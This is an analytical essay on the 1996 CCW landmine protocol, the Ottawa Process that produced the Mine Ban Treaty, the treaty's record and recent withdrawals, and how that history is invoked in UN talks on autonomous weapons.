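# The 1996 landmine protocol, the Ottawa Process and the talks on autonomous weapons

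## The landmine rules agreed by consensus in 1996

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons because of the harm they do to soldiers or civilians. Its parties adopt a decision only when none of them objects. In May 1996 they agreed new rules on landmines, which many governments and most campaigners thought too weak. Supporters of a full ban moved to a separate negotiation and adopted the Mine Ban Treaty within 17 months. Campaigners and some states now cite that history in the CCW's talks on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. How far the comparison holds depends partly on what the CCW's parties achieved in 1996.

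### The treaty and the mine crisis

The convention is mostly procedural. Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, calls it an "umbrella treaty" whose prohibitions are in separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon. A state can accept some protocols and not others. The first three covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby-traps (Protocol II), and incendiary weapons. The original Protocol II forbade indiscriminate use of mines, but as Suter points out in *Land Mines and the 1981 Inhumane Weapons Convention*, it applied only to wars between states, did not cover manufacture or sales, and had no system for checking compliance.

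The CCW adopts texts by consensus, without a vote. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996) shows that the mine rules passed on 3 May 1996 after the president, Johan Molander of Sweden, told delegates he would treat silence as agreement and nobody objected. Everyone drafting the text knew that a single party could block it, so a state that disliked a clause needed no allies to get it softened.

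An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person comes near or touches it, and it can stay live for decades. Suter quotes a United Nations estimate of 4 million mines in Cambodia, a country of about eight million people. After the war there had ended, mines were still killing or maiming 200 to 300 people each month. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch wrote in *International Law and Anti-Personnel Land Mines* that there were about 100 million mines in the ground worldwide, in more than 60 countries. The US State Department estimated that mines killed or maimed 26,000 people each year. These were rough estimates, but the number of mines was clearly growing. The United Nations estimated that clearance teams removed about 100,000 mines in a year in which armies and insurgents laid 2.5 million.

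Human Rights Watch and five other organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, called for a total ban in 1994, according to its *International Conference for the Total Prohibition of Anti-personnel Mines* (1997). By the autumn of 1995, eighteen governments supported an immediate ban, by Goose's count. France had asked in 1993 for a review conference, at which CCW parties can amend protocols or add new ones, and government experts spent four sessions preparing a draft.

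### From Vienna to Geneva

The First Review Conference needed three sessions, according to the United Nations' *Final Document* (1996). It opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995 and sat there until 13 October. Delegates resumed in Geneva for five days in mid-January 1996, and returned there on 22 April for a last session that ended on 3 May.

Sweden had put a total ban into the draft, but according to Goose the delegations in Vienna called it a non-starter and spent almost no time on it. They argued about detectability, self-destruction and how long states would have to replace old stocks. Goose says delegates most often blamed China, Russia, India and Pakistan for preventing agreement on these points. He was a campaigner, but the states' own speeches partly support his account. According to the United Nations (1995) account of the debate, China's delegate defended mines as an effective defensive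 weapon, above all for developing countries, and asked for standards that took account of unequal technology. Russia's deputy foreign minister warned against controls that would frighten states away from the treaty. Cuba wanted to keep the minefields it had laid around the US base at Guantanamo.

The resistance came from states with different aims. Mexico wanted every mine banned, yet it joined China, India and Pakistan in rejecting international fact-finding missions on grounds of sovereignty. India wanted to forbid mines in all civil wars, ban the scattering of mines from a distance and end all transfers, while keeping mines for the long-term defence of borders. It complained that the draft would legitimise the self-destructing "smart" mines that the United States and Britain favoured. Britain did not support a ban until April 1996. In Vienna in 1995, its minister argued that a ban by the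 most responsible countries would change little where mines did the most harm. A few days after the session closed, another minister called a total ban unrealistic (Hansard, 1995).

The Vienna conference did agree on one ban. On 13 October 1995 it adopted by consensus a new Protocol IV, which forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The protocol does not forbid their production, and it exempts blinding that happens as a side effect of other military lasers. The United States had just changed its position and supported the ban, on condition that lasers for targeting and range-finding stayed unrestricted. The consensus rule can therefore produce a ban, even a pre-emptive one. Molander later remarked that the weapons had been on the point of deployment. But no army had to give up anything it relied on, and Goldblat judges that the weapons had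 limited military utility. Mines, by contrast, were already in the arsenals of more than 100 countries.

The January session took up the technical disputes. The United Nations' *Review Conference on Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Concludes First Resumed Session* (1996) reports that proposed transition periods ranged from three to 17 years, with eight years in the president's draft. RFE/RL's *U.N. Land Mine Conference Debates Controls* cited reports that China was asking for a 25-year transition and for permission to use mines that could stay lethal for up to five years.

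The bargaining weakened the text, including its self-destruction standard. Before Vienna, by Goose's account, negotiators were discussing a failure rate of one mine in 1,000. In Vienna they moved towards one in 20. In January delegations appeared ready to accept one in ten, the rate in the final text, though many still wanted one in 20. When the last session opened in April, Russia's delegate said that a "maximalist approach" would destroy the work already done, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 11th Meeting* (1996). The final transition period was nine years, longer than the president had proposed. Australia's delegate said afterwards that a small number of states had made it a precondition for agreement.

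### What Amended Protocol II requires

The revised rules, known as Amended Protocol II, bind every party to a civil war on the territory of a member state, including rebels. This closed the largest gap in the 1980 text, since most mine-laying in those years happened in civil wars. The rules do not cover riots and isolated violence.

Every antipersonnel mine must give an ordinary mine detector a signal equal to that of 8 grammes of iron. Manufacturers had to build the metal for this signal into mines produced after 1 January 1997, but armies can attach it to older mines before laying them.

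When soldiers lay mines by hand, the army must either use mines that destroy and deactivate themselves on a fixed schedule, or keep simple long-lived mines inside a marked perimeter, behind a fence or similar barrier, with military personnel watching the area to keep civilians out. The army must clear such a minefield before abandoning it, unless another state's forces take over the same duties. These obligations lapse if enemy action forces the army out of the area, and resume if it returns. Mines that throw fragments in one direction may be used without a fence for up to 72 hours if they are close to the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians away.

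Mines that aircraft, rockets or artillery scatter are much harder to fence or map, so scattered antipersonnel mines must always self-destruct. They also need a back-up, self-deactivation: a component such as a battery runs down and leaves the mine unable to work. The protocol's Technical Annex sets the figures. Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them arm themselves:

- At most 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, so up to 1,000 may still be live at that point.
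- At most one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days, with both mechanisms taken together. That leaves up to 10.

Hundreds more mines may remain in the ground with dead batteries and intact explosive charges, and someone has to remove them. The figures are also design standards, and the protocol does not assign any outside body to test whether mines meet them.

A party may not transfer any mine whose use the protocol prohibits, and it may supply other mines only to states or authorised state agencies. It may send antipersonnel mines to a state outside the protocol only if that state agrees to apply the rules. After active hostilities end, whoever controls an area must without delay clear the mines there or maintain them behind the required protections. A party that laid mines in territory it no longer holds must provide technical and material help, as far as the party now in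 control permits.

A state could declare on joining that it needed up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force to meet the detectability standard for mines made before 1997 and the self-destruction standards for mines made before entry into force. In the meantime, its older scattered mines had to meet only one of the two requirements. If it chose self-destruction alone, the 1,000 mines that failed to self-destruct in the example above would have no back-up and no date by which they had to stop working. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), dates entry into force to 3 December 1998, so the deferral could run until December 2007. States could not defer the ban on transfers.

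The 1996 protocol left many long-lived mines lawful. Hand-laid antipersonnel mines with no built-in time limit could stay indefinitely in fenced and guarded fields, which suited states with mined borders. The detectability rule did not cover anti-vehicle mines, and scattered anti-vehicle mines needed a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible". China recorded its view that this wording did not prohibit scattered anti-vehicle mines without such a mechanism.

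The definition of an antipersonnel mine also caused concern. The protocol covers a mine "primarily designed" to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Cornelio Sommaruga, the ICRC's president, warned at the opening of the April session that the word "primarily" could undo everything else. A manufacturer could build a mine that worked against both people and vehicles, a government could say it was mainly for stopping vehicles, and the antipersonnel rules would no longer apply. Germany responded on adoption day with a statement for itself and 19 other states, including the United States. They interpreted "primarily" as clarifying only that an anti-vehicle mine does not become an antipersonnel mine because it has an anti-handling device, which sets it off when someone tampers with it. The statement narrowed the loophole for the states that endorsed it, but China, India, Pakistan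 and Russia were not among them. The drafters of the later ban dropped the word, as Maslen and Herby recount in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998).

### Was it worth having?

The ICRC's delegate told the closing meeting that the limits on use were "woefully inadequate", according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting (Second Part)* (1996). He objected that, for the first time, a humanitarian treaty had allowed continued use of an indiscriminate weapon and implicitly promoted new models of it. He also thought that the transfer rules, if states read them narrowly, were weaker than the export moratoria most states already had. The ICBL's speaker said governments had worked hard to make room in the law for antipersonnel mines and had succeeded. Yves Sandoz, the ICRC's director for law and principles, blamed the procedure, writing in *Mine ban a fight of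 "human compassion"* that the "practice of consensus" had guaranteed a modest answer to a humanitarian crisis.

The consensus rule explains the long deferral and the missing verification system much better than it explains the missing ban. The ICRC's report, *Third Session of the Review Conference of States Parties* (1996), counts nearly half of the 51 participating parties as supporters of a total ban, which was too few to win a majority vote, let alone one requiring two-thirds. Molander told the meeting that most states probably still opposed a ban. To get one, its supporters needed a different set of participants as well as a different voting rule, and Canada's delegate confirmed that day that his government would host a meeting of pro-ban states in the autumn.

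The case for the protocol rests on which states accepted it. Switzerland's delegate, who wanted a total ban, said that even insufficient restrictions on the whole international community were better than none. Three years later, *U.S. Ratifies Amended CCW Landmines Protocol*, published by the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, reported a US official's similar view that the protocol's real value lay in binding states that had stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty. It also noted that China and Pakistan had already ratified the protocol. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee made the same argument in *Senate Executive Report 106-2*. India joined the protocol later in 1999 and Russia in 2005. The four states Goose had named as obstacles in Vienna are therefore all parties to it, as is the United States, and none of the five belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty.

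Ratification does not show that the rules protected anyone, but there is some evidence that they changed behaviour. Pakistan told the closing meeting that it had frozen a programme of scattered mines that would not have met the new standards, and had ordered an end to production of undetectable ones. This was Pakistan's own account, and the protocol gave nobody the power to check it. Bryden (2010), in *Examining the Effectiveness of International Landmine Regimes*, describes a prevailing view that the protocol was ineffective and the Mine Ban Treaty was a success. He also found that research on the practical effects of both treaties was limited, and that some people who work on mine clearance were sceptical of both.

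## How the Ottawa Process produced a ban, and how the ban has held

Canada announced a meeting of pro-ban states on 3 May 1996, as the CCW conference closed. Only a little over 40 governments then supported a total ban, according to Maslen and Herby, two ICRC lawyers who took part in the later negotiations. Many diplomats thought Amended Protocol II was the strictest agreement possible.

### From Ottawa to Oslo

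The meeting ran from 3 to 5 October 1996. Fifty states attended as full participants, including the United States, Britain, France, Finland and Poland. Another 24 came as observers, including Russia, India and Pakistan. China was on neither list. At the closing session Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 and sign a treaty. The invitation surprised the governments present, but the ICRC, the ICBL and the UN Secretary-General backed Axworthy at once. According to Casey-Maslen (2010), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, Austria's delegation had brought a draft treaty but had not circulated it. Austria sent the draft to governments in November.

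The core group running what people now called the Ottawa Process had ten members: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. On 10 December the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 51/45S, which urged states to "pursue vigorously" a binding agreement against the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Maslen and Herby give the vote as 157 to 0 with 10 abstentions; Casey-Maslen gives 155 in favour. The resolution's key paragraph named no forum or date, so a government could vote for it without accepting Canada's plan. Six months later, 97 states endorsed that plan.

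Attendance grew with each meeting. Representatives of 111 governments met in Vienna from 12 to 14 February 1997 to comment on the Austrian draft, and 121 governments met in Bonn on 24 and 25 April to discuss how to check compliance. Some wanted the detailed verification found in disarmament treaties. Others, including the ICRC, cared more about a clear prohibition. The ICRC pointed out that states had largely respected earlier weapons bans that had no verification. Austria issued revised drafts in March and May. Attendance reached 156 states at the Brussels meeting from 24 to 27 June.

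The negotiating conference opened in Oslo on 1 September under Jacob Selebi of South Africa and adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September. Maslen and Herby report that 121 governments signed it in Ottawa in December, while Casey-Maslen puts the number at 122. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, after 40 states had ratified it.

### Who could vote, and on what

The Brussels Declaration called for a comprehensive ban, the destruction of stocks and international help with clearance. It made the third Austrian draft the basis for negotiation in Oslo and repeated the goal of signing a treaty before the end of 1997. The organisers allowed only the 97 states that endorsed the declaration to vote in Oslo. Any other state could attend as an observer, alongside the ICRC and the ICBL.

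The Oslo rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The conference never needed one, but the possibility of a vote meant that a state seeking an exception could not block agreement alone, as it could in Geneva. It had to win over two-thirds of a group whose members had all just endorsed a comprehensive ban. If all 97 had voted, an amendment would have needed 65 votes, and 33 could have defeated it. Delaying would not have helped much either, because the conference had at most three weeks and Canada expected signatures in December.

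The United States tested these rules with a series of proposals:

- It asked for an exception covering forces that support a United Nations command where that command has concluded an armistice. This was meant for Korea. Delegates discussed it at length, inside and outside the hall, and turned it down.
- It wanted to exempt antipersonnel mines in mixed systems, which combine them with anti-vehicle mines so that soldiers cannot easily remove the larger ones. The other delegations refused.
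- It proposed that states need not destroy mines that were on their territory but belonged to someone else, which would have covered American stocks in allied countries. This failed as well.

The conference also considered a transition period during which any state could defer its obligations. The United States thought the version on offer was not enough for it to join early, and delegates dropped the idea. The parties in Geneva had accepted a nine-year deferral to keep a few reluctant states on board, but the delegates in Oslo kept the ban intact, and the United States did not join.

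The word "primarily" was dropped from the definition of an antipersonnel mine in a similar way. Austria's first draft had copied it from the 1996 protocol, and the Vienna meeting was about evenly divided on keeping it. Under the consensus rule, the word would probably have stayed. But the states most active in the process came to agree with the ICRC and the ICBL that it should go, and Austria deleted it in March. Austria also added an exemption for anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which mirrored the interpretation Germany had read out in Geneva. Sweden and Britain worried about a mismatch with the 1996 definition, and delegates argued over the word again in Oslo, but the final treaty left it out and included the exemption.

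The organisers compromised, mostly on deadlines and enforcement. Austria's first draft gave states one year to destroy their stocks and five to clear mines from the ground, while the treaty gives them four and ten. The draft would also have required states to prosecute people who killed or seriously injured others with mines in wartime, wherever the crime took place. The final text leaves penalties to national law.

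Besides the procedure, Maslen and Herby credit Selebi's chairmanship, the political will that governments had built up, and the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. She was a prominent campaigner against mines and had died the weekend before the conference opened. A two-thirds rule would have achieved little if 97 governments had not already wanted roughly the same treaty. Australia raised a drawback of the method in Brussels, suggesting that a treaty without universal membership might become a "permanent partial solution".

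### What the treaty requires

Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. No state can join with reservations. The differences from the 1996 rules are large:

| | Amended Protocol II (1996) | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Lawful if the mines self-destruct or lie in fenced, guarded fields | Total ban |
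| Production | Lawful if ordinary detectors can find the mines | Total ban |
| Stocks | No general duty to destroy them | Destruction within four years of joining |
| Transfers | Lawful between states for permitted mines | Only for destruction or for training in clearance |
| Mines in the ground | Clearance or continued fencing after active hostilities | Clearance within ten years of joining, with extensions of up to ten years at a time |
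| Compliance | No outside inspection | Regular reports, and possible fact-finding missions |
| Anti-vehicle mines | Some limits | Outside the treaty |
| Rebel forces | Direct obligations | Obligations only through national law |

The 1996 protocol goes further than the Ottawa treaty on anti-vehicle mines and rebel forces. Colombia and the ICBL wanted the treaty to expressly regulate every party to a conflict, but the final text does not. The omission matters because armed groups now lay many of the mines that hurt people.

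The treaty also lets each party keep the "minimum number absolutely necessary" of mines for training in detection and clearance. Several governments said in Oslo that one or two thousand would be enough. Landmine Monitor (2025), the ICBL's annual report, found that 62 parties still kept some and Bangladesh and Finland each had more than 12,000.

### The record since 1999

The treaty now has 162 parties, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press story on the latest Landmine Monitor, released on 24 November 2026. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

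The clearest achievement is the destruction of stockpiled mines. According to Casey-Maslen, parties had destroyed 42 million by late 2009. Global Rift's newsletter article *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), citing the new Monitor, reports that the total is now more than 55 million and that 94 states have finished destroying their stocks. Much of the credit belongs to the treaty, since it required states to destroy their stocks by a deadline, although some governments were willing to act without one. Canada, for example, had destroyed its 92,551 mines before the end of 1997. Greece and Ukraine still held stocks in 2025, long after their deadlines of 2008 and 2010.

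Clearance has gone more slowly. Thirty-two parties have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia in March 2026. In 2014 the parties set a goal of completing all clearance by 2025, but only five finished between then and the 2025 edition of the Monitor. Of the 32 countries with current deadlines in that edition, 26 had been working on clearance for 20 years or more. The number of contaminated states fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift. The new Monitor counts at least 65 states and other areas with suspected or confirmed contamination, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the British mine-clearance charity MAG. The two categories may not match exactly, so differences in what was counted could explain part of the increase.

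The casualty figures are harder to interpret. In the mid-1990s, the US State Department roughly estimated that mines killed or maimed 26,000 people each year. The Monitor recorded 6,279 casualties in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025, the highest figure since 2020. The Monitor's figures count only recorded cases, and they also include casualties from other unexploded munitions. Casualties have probably fallen a long way since the 1990s, but the figures are not comparable enough to show by how much.

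The recent increase in casualties has been mostly in countries outside the treaty. Myanmar and Syria, which are not parties, had 1,891 and 1,602 casualties in 2025, together about half the world total. Syria's count rose by 587 in a year, while the world total rose by 650. One of the Monitor's editors attributed the Syrian figure to people returning home after the fall of the Assad government. In 2024, improvised mines that victims set off caused 2,077 casualties, more than any other type of device. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011.

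It is uncertain how much of the long decline came from the treaty. Wars ended, and donors paid for clearance. The United States, which never joined the treaty, has been the largest donor. The trade in mines was also shrinking before the treaty. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992, and in 1993 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to call for a worldwide moratorium on exports.

Supporters often say that the treaty also restrained states that stayed out, by making the weapon shameful. There is some evidence for this, though stigma seems to have worked best on governments that could do without mines. In 2009 China voted for a General Assembly resolution supporting the treaty. The United States produced no new antipersonnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, according to Abramson (2026),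 in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. But the American export policy predates the treaty, and for most of that time American forces had little need of mines. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022. The latest Monitor also records new use by Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, and by armed groups in at least a dozen countries.

### Withdrawals and Ukraine's suspension

Several states on Russia's border joined the ban late. Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia joined in 2004 and Latvia in 2005, and Finland and then Poland followed from 2012, according to *Legality and Reality*, a brief from an Estonian defence institute (Delval and Rogers, 2026). In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland's prime minister did the same in April. All five governments gave the same reason, that Russia's full-scale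 invasion of Ukraine had changed their security situation.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that the Baltic states submitted their withdrawals on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. A withdrawal takes effect six months after the United Nations receives it, so the Baltic states became the first parties to leave on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

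The treaty also says that if a state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. Austria's first draft would have let a state leave on 90 days' notice if its "supreme interests" were in danger. Some negotiators wanted no right of withdrawal at all, because they thought governments would be most tempted to use it in wartime, when the ban mattered most. Mexico proposed the delay, borrowing it from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. None of the five states was at war, so the rule did not delay their withdrawal. It may have encouraged them to leave early, since a government that thinks it will need mines in a war has to withdraw well before the war begins.

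Ukraine could not leave in this way, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension. During the negotiations in Oslo, one state had asked for a right to use mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security", which the others firmly rejected, and several more had tried and failed to secure an exception for periods of armed conflict. Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine’s suspension not allowed under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* records that several parties, including Norway, Austria and Switzerland, sent the UN Secretary-General formal objections. In December 2025 the parties' annual meeting affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension. Neither the objections nor the meeting's statement has changed Ukraine's conduct. The 2025 Monitor reported increasing signs that Ukraine was using antipersonnel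 mines, and the 2026 edition found that it had been.

At the same meeting, the parties expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was too weak. On 2 December, while the delegates were in session, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the 2022 policy that had limited American use of mines. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. The Marshall Islands and Tonga, however, joined the treaty in 2025, and Lebanon has joined since. On 30 November 2026, the day the parties' next annual meeting was due to open in Geneva, the ICRC's vice-president said that any use of antipersonnel mines, by anyone, must be condemned.

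### Does the ban handicap states facing Russia?

Critics argue that a ban the likely attacker has not accepted restrains only the defender. Russia never gave up antipersonnel mines, though its neighbours did. Mines slow an attacking force and channel it towards the defender's guns, so they are most useful to a small army with a long border. Global Rift quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry as arguing that Russia's mass use of them since 2022 has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". China had made a related argument in Vienna in 1995.

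The treaty has always allowed its parties to lay anti-vehicle mines, the kind that stop tanks. Critics can answer that soldiers on foot can remove those mines if nothing protects them, which is why the United States wanted to keep mixed systems in 1997.

Supporters of the treaty argue mainly from the harm mines do after they are laid. Human Rights Watch's *Five European states withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) calls the danger to civilians unnecessary. Mark Hiznay, an editor of the Monitor, said that mines laid now could take decades and enormous resources to clear, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*. Some delegations also reject the claim that the military value of mines outweighs the harm to people. In a June statement to the parties, *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), Norwegian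 People's Aid cited Lebanon, which joined during a conflict on its own territory, as proof that no emergency justifies using the weapon.

Lebanon's decision shows that a state under attack can accept the ban, but it is weak evidence on whether Finland or Estonia could defend a land border with Russia as well without mines. Ukraine's war also doesn't show how a state that fully complied would have fared, because Ukraine had never finished destroying its old stocks, received American mines in late 2024, and has been laying mines itself. The supporters have a stronger case about civilians, since the clearance record shows how long mined land stays dangerous, but that harm depends on how many mines the five states lay and where.

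If the five states lay antipersonnel mines, the 1996 rules on fencing, self-destruction and clearance will apply, because all five remain parties to Amended Protocol II. Maslen and Herby wrote in 1998 that states which kept using antipersonnel mines should treat that protocol as the absolute minimum.

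## How the landmine history entered the debate on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2025

Several of the people who had won the landmine ban later campaigned against autonomous weapons. *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017) reports that ten non-governmental organisations, some of which had belonged to the ICBL, formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012. The campaign's leaders included Jody Williams, who had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the ICBL. The campaign wanted the weapons banned before armies deployed them. In November 2013 the CCW's parties accepted a French proposal to discuss the subject.

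### A fallback from the beginning

Within a year the campaign had proposed, in its background paper *The Convention on Conventional Weapons and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), that like-minded states should consider a free-standing process if the CCW could not agree on a prohibition. The paper covered the landmine history in one sentence, saying that the CCW adopted a weak protocol in 1996 and that this led to the Ottawa Process. It gave a similar account of cluster munitions. It argued that consensus tends to produce "lowest common denominator" outcomes, though it acknowledged the blinding laser ban as an exception. It also said that the campaign was not seeking limits on certain uses or types of weapon.

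The parties to the CCW held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, which first met in November 2017. The group could discuss the weapons and report on them, but it had no mandate to negotiate a legal text.

In a March 2019 statement published by Human Rights Watch, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that states had made weapons treaties outside the United Nations before. It said that if the CCW could not deliver a negotiating mandate that year, "it is time to look elsewhere". In November the parties agreed to continue the talks, and the campaign still attended them.

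### The 2021 review conference

The expert group spent 2021 preparing recommendations for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. Its Belgian chair combined the states' proposals in a single paper, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Article 36, a British organisation in the campaign, says the most militarised states then removed every point of agreement "until there was literally nothing left". The group made no recommendations to the conference.

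The conference met in Geneva from 13 to 17 December. Human Rights Watch (2021) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic had urged states in a briefing to agree a negotiating mandate there or start negotiations elsewhere. They named India, Russia and the United States as the most prominent opponents of a new treaty. The campaign counted 68 states in favour of one.

The parties instead told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records. The group would meet for ten days in 2022. The parties left room for a treaty by inviting the group to take existing CCW protocols as an example, but they did not tell anyone to draft one, and the group still had to adopt its report by consensus.

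The campaign said the situation now resembled the conditions that had led to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. In a press release included in UNA-UK's *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails but hope emerges for new route*, it said a process outside the CCW was likely.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies such campaigns, thought the failure was good news for the campaigners. In World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots' Has Just Been Cleared*, she argued that they had used eight years of CCW meetings to meet diplomats, test arguments and recruit sympathetic governments, and had never needed to persuade the states that could block a treaty. A visible failure, she said, would discredit those states and give the others a reason to leave the CCW. She was surprised that the campaign had not left after the 2016 review conference,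 since the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns had each left after one review conference.

Carpenter explains why the campaign ignored its own 2019 deadline. She also notes that it lacked a government willing to host and pay for a separate process, as Canada had been for landmines. She expected one to come forward soon and predicted that governments would next meet about a treaty somewhere other than Geneva, but the expert group met in Geneva again in March 2022.

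### The fullest version of the argument

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), written with the Harvard clinic, based a detailed proposal on the precedent. Stephen Goose, who had campaigned for the mine ban in the 1990s, was one of its editors.

The report attributed the CCW's stalemate to the lack of a common purpose, the consensus rule, the absence of deadlines and attempts to shut out civil society. Its examples came from the 2022 meetings. In March, Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its delegates could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly owing to sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. The dispute took up two of the five days, and the group spent the other three in informal talks behind closed doors. In July, Russia and India tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft report. The group also could not agree whether to meet for 10 or 20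 days the following year.

Human Rights Watch contrasted this record with three treaties. The first was the Mine Ban Treaty, and the second was the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs and often leave unexploded ones behind. In 2006, months after Israel had used cluster munitions heavily in Lebanon, a group of states asked the CCW's Third Review Conference to negotiate a protocol on them, but several others refused. On the last day of the conference, Norway announced that it would start its own process.

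Norway's process for a treaty on cluster munitions followed the Ottawa method, including a declaration that states had to endorse to take part and a rule allowing decisions by two-thirds vote, which was never used. At the first meeting, in Oslo in February 2007, 46 states endorsed the goal of a treaty. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the text. China, Russia and the United States did not take part. The process showed that the Ottawa method could work a second time and could start with a small group of states.

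The third precedent was the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, negotiated through the UN General Assembly. States adopted it by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. The Netherlands voted against it, which would have blocked the treaty under a consensus rule. No nuclear-armed state took part.

The report drew four features of a successful process from these cases. States should commit to a common purpose before they negotiate, so that they argue about the details of a treaty rather than whether to have one. They should be able to vote, because the prospect of losing encourages compromise. They should set a deadline early; the three negotiations took between seven and 15 months. They should include a wide range of countries, civil society groups and survivors.

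The explanation is plausible, but all three cases ended in a treaty, so they cannot show how often a process with these features fails. Some features also mattered more than others. Nobody voted on the mine or cluster munitions texts, while the entry declarations kept opponents from taking part in decisions. Excluding opponents makes a treaty easier to write but leaves them outside it.

The report also answered four objections that governments had raised or might raise:

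- Some treaty supporters feared that leaving would look like bad faith, because they had asked for progress in the CCW. Human Rights Watch replied that the goal mattered more than the forum, and that work in the CCW could continue alongside.
- A treaty made outside the United Nations might lack legitimacy. The report pointed out that the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties at the time and the CCW 126.
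- The states developing the weapons might not come. They would be free to join, the report said, and a treaty could influence them even if they refused.
- A humanitarian process might neglect security. The report answered that an arms race and the spread of the weapons were security problems too, and that a binding treaty would address them better than voluntary rules.

The reply on legitimacy is convincing because governments treat the Mine Ban Treaty as law. The argument depends mostly on the answer about developers, but the report covers that answer in only a few paragraphs.

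### Two different warnings

Campaigners have used the landmine history to give two different warnings about the consensus rule. The first is that talks under it produce no agreement. The second is that they produce a weak protocol, after which governments can say they have dealt with the problem and pressure for a strong treaty declines.

The 2006 and 2021 conferences fit the first warning. Amended Protocol II fits the second, because the CCW did agree detailed new law in 1996, and critics objected to what that law allowed. Cluster munitions were therefore a closer precedent for 2021 than the run-up to the mine ban, which the campaign used as its comparison.

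Even then, 1996 bears out only half of the second warning. The protocol was weak, but the Ottawa Process began within months.

A weak agreement on autonomous weapons might do more to end the debate than the 1996 protocol did for landmines, because there are no hospital wards full of identifiable victims to keep the issue in the news. Human Rights Watch worried that two proposals from 2022 would have this effect: a set of principles and good practices from the United States and five allies, and a British plan for a document on how existing law applies. It thought such texts would legitimise autonomous weapons that followed the guidelines. The ICRC had said much the same about mines in 1996.

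Supporters have to decide how long to wait if the danger is that nothing will happen, and which texts they would refuse if the danger is a weak protocol. The second decision will be harder for a government that has spent years asking for an agreement.

### The General Assembly votes

From 2023, supporters also worked through the UN General Assembly in New York. On 1 November that year its First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions, according to *The story so far*, Stop Killer Robots' chronology of its own campaign. The resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views. The committee adopted a second resolution in 2024, by 161 votes to three. It led to two days of consultations in May 2025, which 96 states attended. A third resolution had the support of 156 states in the autumn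 of 2025.

*Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the journal Ethik und Militär, takes the support for the first resolution and a series of regional conferences as a sign that many states wanted to escape the consensus rule. The vote is weak evidence of this, because a government content with the CCW could also support a collection of views or a round of consultations. The General Assembly's 1996 landmine resolution had won wide support in the same way. The campaign itself complained that heavily armed states had cut down the 2024 text and kept formal work on a treaty inside the CCW.

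In 2025, Brazil read the expert group a statement in which 42 states, about a third of the CCW's parties, said they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the chair's draft. But that text was drafted in the CCW, and the states did not offer to negotiate elsewhere.

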